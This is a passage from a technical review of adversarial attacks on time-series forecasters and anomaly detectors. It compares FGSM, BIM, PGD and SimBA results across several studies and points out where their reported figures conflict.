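| Household power | LSTM | 12.3% | 22.9% | 1.9 |
| Household power | GRU | 11.0% | 21.7% | 2.0 |
| Share prices | CNN | 16.0% | 35.2% | 2.2 |
| Share prices | LSTM | 12.9% | 27.2% | 2.1 |
| Share prices | GRU | 13.1% | 28.9% | 2.2 |

A larger perturbation can't explain BIM's lead, because its reach was exactly $\epsilon$. BIM did better because it recomputed the gradient.

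The transfer results suggest that FGSM was overshooting. On the share prices, FGSM perturbations computed on the CNN raised the LSTM's error by 16.9%, more than the 12.9% from perturbations computed on the LSTM itself. The GRU's error rose by 16.2% with the CNN's perturbations and 13.1% with its own. BIM also transferred better than FGSM between every pair of networks on both data sets, whereas on wearable sensors FGSM usually transfers better.

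The individual hours that Mode and Hoque describe are far from typical. BIM lowered the CNN's household forecast from 2.10 to 0.37 kW at one hour and raised it from 4.51 to 6.94 kW at another, but it increased RMSE by only 25.9%. If it had pushed every forecast further from the outcome by at least 1.73 kW, the smaller of these two changes, the clean RMSE would have to be at least 2.3 kW, which is more than the original 2.10 kW forecast.

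### The same data with a much larger rise

Krishan and colleagues averaged the same household data by day and used one day's readings to predict the next day's power. Their RMSE figures are on a scale from 0 to 1, with the percentage rise in brackets:

| $\epsilon$ | FGSM | BIM |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.117 (54%) | 0.129 (68%) |
| 0.10 | 0.174 (128%) | 0.203 (166%) |
| 0.15 | 0.237 (210%) | 0.287 (275%) |
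| 0.20 | 0.304 (298%) | 0.378 (394%) |
| 0.25 | 0.375 (390%) | 0.458 (499%) |

At $\epsilon = 0.2$, FGSM raised the error of this LSTM by 298%, compared with 12.3% for the LSTM of Mode and Hoque. A difference in clean accuracy alone can't explain the gap, because an absolute rise of 0.2275 would equal 12.3% only if the clean RMSE were 1.85 times the full range of the data. The studies also differ in time resolution, window length, network and possibly scaling. If Mode and Hoque standardised their data instead of using min-max scaling, the same $\epsilon$ allowed perturbations several times smaller in physical units.

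BIM again leads because it recomputes the gradient at each step. Krishan and colleagues used a step size of $\alpha = 0.01$ and set the number of steps to the smaller of $4 + \epsilon/\alpha$ and $1.25\,\epsilon/\alpha$. At $\epsilon = 0.2$ that gives 24 steps, which could move a value by up to $1.2\epsilon$ in total. BIM can therefore use its whole budget of $\epsilon$, and clipping keeps it from exceeding that budget.

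Random noise might have substantially raised this model's error because its input has only seven readings. If the readings had equal slopes, perturbing them with random signs would shift the forecast by about $0.2275/2.6 = 0.09$. Combined with the clean error, this gives an RMSE of about 0.115, a rise of roughly 50% without using the gradient.

The paper's other model predicts how many days, up to five, remain before a hard disk fails. BIM with $\epsilon = 11$ on the 0–255 scale raised its RMSE from 0.0715 to 0.3609, or 405%, while FGSM raised it to 0.298. The paper doesn't make clear whether these errors are in days. If they are, BIM increased the typical error from 1.7 hours to 8.7. If the targets also run from 0 to 255, the rise is about 0.1% of the range. The largest percentage increase for household power, 499%, is not much higher but corresponds to 38% of the range.

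The six FGSM and BIM baseline errors that a later paper, *INTARG*, lists for household power match those of Krishan and colleagues to three decimals. But *INTARG* uses a CNN on data recorded every minute, so the baseline figures seem to come from a different model at a different time resolution. If so, the reported 2.17-fold advantage on household power doesn't measure the benefit of choosing when to attack. On *INTARG*'s own CNN, the error under BIM was 0.3% to 11% higher than under FGSM, but the paper doesn't give BIM's step settings.

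### Wind power

Heinrich and colleagues attacked two forecasters of wind power over the next eight hours. An LSTM predicts the output of a single wind farm from a short series of wind speeds, and a CNN predicts the output of all Germany from weather maps of 8,500 cells each. Their attack, which they call PGD, starts from the clean input like BIM and takes 100 steps with a reach of $2\epsilon$. They checked that doubling the number of steps didn't make it more successful. The errors below are RMSE as a percentage of installed capacity:

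| Model | Clean | Random noise | Iterative attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 12.90 | 13.01 | 15.30 |
| LSTM, adversarially trained | 13.24 | 13.29 | 14.99 |
| CNN | 5.24 | 5.22 | 46.18 |
| CNN, adversarially trained | 6.22 | 6.21 | 7.77 |

The attack raised the ordinary CNN's error by 781% and the LSTM's by 19%, a ratio of 42. In absolute terms, the errors rose by 40.9 and 2.4 points, a ratio of 17. The CNN is far more vulnerable by either measure, but its low error on clean data exaggerates the percentage gap.

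The value $\epsilon = 0.15$ in standardised units was chosen because it corresponds to a wind-speed change of about 0.5 m/s. According to the power curve of a common turbine, such a change should never alter the true output by more than 10% of rated power. The CNN's error rose by four times that limit, so its forecast changed far more than a turbine's output would. The LSTM's error rose by much less than the limit, which may be a reasonable response to the change in wind speed. Few studies of time series allow this comparison with a physical limit.

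The noise baseline is weaker than it looks. Heinrich and colleagues drew Gaussian noise 100 times and kept the most damaging draw. If they scaled each draw so that its largest value was $\epsilon$, a typical value across the five maps behind one CNN prediction would be less than a quarter of $\epsilon$, whereas the iterative attack can change every cell by the full $\epsilon$. Still, noise four times as large would probably not close the 41-point gap.

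They had no FGSM results to compare, because their main interest was in targeted attacks. To score these, they combine two measures:

$$\text{PRS} = \min\!\left(1,\ e^{\,1 - E_{\text{adv}}/E_{\text{clean}}}\right), \qquad \text{DRS} = \min\!\left(1,\ e^{\,1 - D_{\text{clean}}/D_{\text{adv}}}\right).$$

Here $E$ is the forecast's RMSE against the outcome and $D$ is its RMSE against the attacker's target. Doubling $E$ lowers the first score from 1 to 0.37, and halving $D$ lowers the second score by the same amount. The total score is their harmonic mean. For target forecasts that rise, fall, stay constant or zigzag, the CNN's total score was at most 0.01 and the LSTM's was at least 0.86. Bringing one LSTM forecast close to its target required increasing $\epsilon$ to 3, twenty times the standard budget.

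The second score can mislead when the target is a range. If the clean forecast already lies inside the attacker's range, its distance from that range is zero and the formula gives a perfect 1, as though the model had resisted the attack. Wind output is often low, so this probably explains why the CNN scored 0.59 when the attacker's target was 0 to 25% of capacity, but 0.18 or less for the three higher ranges.

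### Transformers and pre-trained forecasters

The attacks of Su and colleagues on iTransformer and three other forecasters raised errors by only a few per cent when each reading had to change by the same amount in every window, with PGD held back by its short reach. Zhang and colleagues found far larger effects on some pre-trained models. They used univariate inputs of 128 steps and compared PGD with SimBA, a black-box search that tries random directions and keeps those that help. The figures are the average rise in error across eight data sets, as a multiple of the clean error:

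| Model | PGD | SimBA |
|---|---|---|
| TimesFM | 33.1 | 2.2 |
| Moirai | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| UniTS | 0.47 | 0.07 |
| TimeMoE | 0.31 | 0.77 |
| TabPFN-TS | – | 1.35 |
| Chronos | – | 0.43 |

SimBA did more damage than PGD to TimeMoE on all eight data sets, a sign that gradient masking makes TimeMoE look like the most robust of the four models attacked with PGD. TimeMoE sends each input through only some parts of its network, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that this switching disrupts the gradients. They did not run PGD on Chronos or TabPFN-TS, which convert readings to discrete values and so limit access to gradients.

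Small figures in this table may also correspond to large changes in the forecast, because the attacker's label was the model's own forecast and the measure was an absolute error. By the earlier calculation, a rise of 0.31 could mean the attack moved TimeMoE's forecast by 1.3 times its usual error. But Zhang and colleagues warn that the ratio exaggerates an attack's effect on models with very low clean errors, and they also plot absolute errors.

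PGD took 300 steps of 0.05, so it could change each value by at most 15, while its budget grew with the variance of the input. On standardised data the budgets were between 0.25 and 1, well within that limit. On raw data with a variance of 1,000, the smallest budget would be 250, and PGD could use only 6% of it. The study did not include FGSM, so we can't tell from it what the repeated steps added. Larger models were generally more vulnerable to PGD, although TimesFM with 200 million parameters was more vulnerable than the version with 500 million.

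### What the threshold does

Suppose a detector raises an alarm when its score exceeds 1, and an attack adds 0.5 to every score. If normal windows score 0.2, the attack causes no false alarms. If they score 0.6, every one causes a false alarm. A threshold that follows the moving average of recent scores would rise during the attack. The same attack might then cause few alarms and hide real anomalies, because their scores no longer stand out.

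Most detection studies report the F1 score, which combines missed anomalies and false alarms:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{anomalies caught}}{2 \times \text{anomalies caught} + \text{false alarms} + \text{anomalies missed}}.$$

A detector that catches 9 of 10 anomalies with one false alarm has an F1 of 0.90. An attack that hides five more anomalies lowers the F1 to 0.53, and so does an attack that adds 14 false alarms. An operator would respond to these attacks very differently, so a study needs to report both missed anomalies and false alarms.

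### Satellite, rover and server data

Tariq and colleagues attacked three detectors with $\epsilon = 0.1$ in standardised units. These are the F1 scores for two of them, MSCRED and MTAD-GAT. For the transfer attacks, they computed the perturbations on a simpler model:

| Detector and data | Channels | Clean | FGSM | PGD | Transferred FGSM | Transferred PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSCRED, synthetic | 30 | 0.890 | 0.493 | 0.492 | 0.671 | 0.655 |
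| MTAD-GAT, Mars rover | 27 | 0.950 | 0.719 | 0.687 | 0.751 | 0.727 |
| MTAD-GAT, SMAP satellite | 55 | 0.894 | 0.804 | 0.775 | 0.847 | 0.815 |
| MTAD-GAT, servers | 28 | 0.999 | 0.803 | 0.665 | 0.852 | 0.749 |

The third detector, CLMPPCA, monitors the Korean satellite. PGD raised its prediction error on all ten subsystems to between 1.1 and 2.3 times the level under FGSM. Tariq and colleagues describe the increase over clean data as up to twentyfold, but their figures show increases of up to 42-fold. F1 was still 0.50 on every subsystem under both attacks. Once every score is on the same side of the threshold, a stronger attack can't change F1 further.

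This configuration of PGD was stronger than FGSM even though both had the same perturbation budget. It used 40 gradients per run and possibly several random starts, which may have helped, but its coarse steps may have weakened it. The results don't show how much each of these contributed.

The attacks' effect on the alarms is less clear. Tariq and colleagues write that every MSCRED score exceeded the threshold, so the detector flagged everything. That would give a recall of 1 and a precision of about 0.01, the share of anomalies in the data. But their table gives a recall of 0.500 and a precision of 0.487.

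Those numbers make sense if each measure is an average over the normal and anomalous classes. On clean data, MSCRED caught three of the five anomalies, a recall of 0.6, which averages with a recall of 1 for normal data to give the 0.800 in the table. Under attack, however, an averaged precision of 0.487 fits a detector that flags almost nothing, since one that flags everything would score below 0.01. The table and the text therefore describe opposite failures, and the F1 of 0.50 for CLMPPCA raises the same doubt.

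The accounts of the rover data also conflict. The main text reports many false alarms, while the appendix reports fewer alarms than on clean data and more missed anomalies. For the server data, the main results give only F1 scores, but the appendix reports many false alarms under both attacks, with more under PGD than FGSM.

A noise test would be especially useful for detectors that predict or reconstruct readings. If a detector compares its predictions with perturbed readings, random changes of $\pm 0.1$ add 0.01 to the mean squared error even when the predictions stay the same. The clean error on one of the satellite's subsystems was 0.015, so if that is a squared error, noise alone would raise it by two thirds. FGSM raised it much further, to 0.201, but noise would also change the predictions by an unknown amount.

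Tariq and colleagues found that versions of FGSM and PGD with an L2 limit had almost no effect on MSCRED, and they suggest that such attacks are harder to optimise. The attacks may also have been weak because the L2 limit allows smaller changes. With a limit of 0.1, each reading in a window of 300 would typically change by 0.006, compared with 0.1 under standard FGSM.

### Household energy anomalies

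Telila and colleagues studied federated learning, in which each household trains a model on its own data and a server averages the resulting weights. The input is one channel of 24 hourly electricity readings from one of 19 Canadian households. Because real anomalies were scarce, they made their own by setting one or two hours to zero, or by raising or lowering them by 50% to 150%. The models output a probability that the day is anomalous, so they are two-class classifiers. The table shows their accuracy when the attack takes place after training:

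| Model | Clean | Random noise | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, central training | 95.7% | 94.0% | 50.6% | 18.1% |
| LSTM, federated | 91.6% | 91.4% | 49.8% | 25.6% |
| Transformer, central training | 96.2% | 93.1% | 38.7% | 17.9% |
| Transformer, federated | 86.7% | 86.1% | 34.1% | 27.1% |

The noise had a variance of 0.1, while FGSM moved each reading by 0.5, a squared change of 0.25, so FGSM had 2.5 times the energy of the noise. That difference is unlikely to explain why noise lowered accuracy by at most 3.1 points and FGSM by at least 41.8, so the direction of the perturbation mattered a great deal.

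PGD's lead over FGSM is less informative. As printed, the paper's PGD takes ten steps of size $\epsilon$ from the clean series and never clips, so at $\epsilon = 0.5$ it can move a reading by 5, while FGSM moves it by 0.5. The plot shows PGD staying closer to the clean series than FGSM, which doesn't fit this formula, because ten steps of $\pm 0.5$ leave a reading either where it started or at least 1.0 away. The code probably used smaller steps or clipping, but the two attacks can't be compared without those settings.

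The budget may also be large enough to change the correct answer. If the readings are in kilowatt-hours and typical hourly use is 1 kWh or less, a change of 0.5 is as large as some anomalies the models learned to detect.

Both attacks reduce accuracy more for the centrally trained models than for the federated ones in the table, yet Telila and colleagues conclude that federated models are more vulnerable. Some of their other figures are inconsistent. They report that noise changed 12.5% of the centrally trained transformer's predictions, but its accuracy was 96.24% on clean data and 93.11% on noisy data, so with two classes at most 10.7% could have changed.

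They also attacked the training data, so the model learned from perturbed windows and was tested on clean ones. Nine of the 19 households perturbed 30% of their data with $\epsilon = 0.5$. The federated LSTM's accuracy fell to 36.6% with FGSM and 23.5% with PGD, compared with 90.1% with noise and 40.7% with flipped labels. With $\epsilon$ at 0.1 or 0.2, accuracy stayed near 89% under both gradient attacks.
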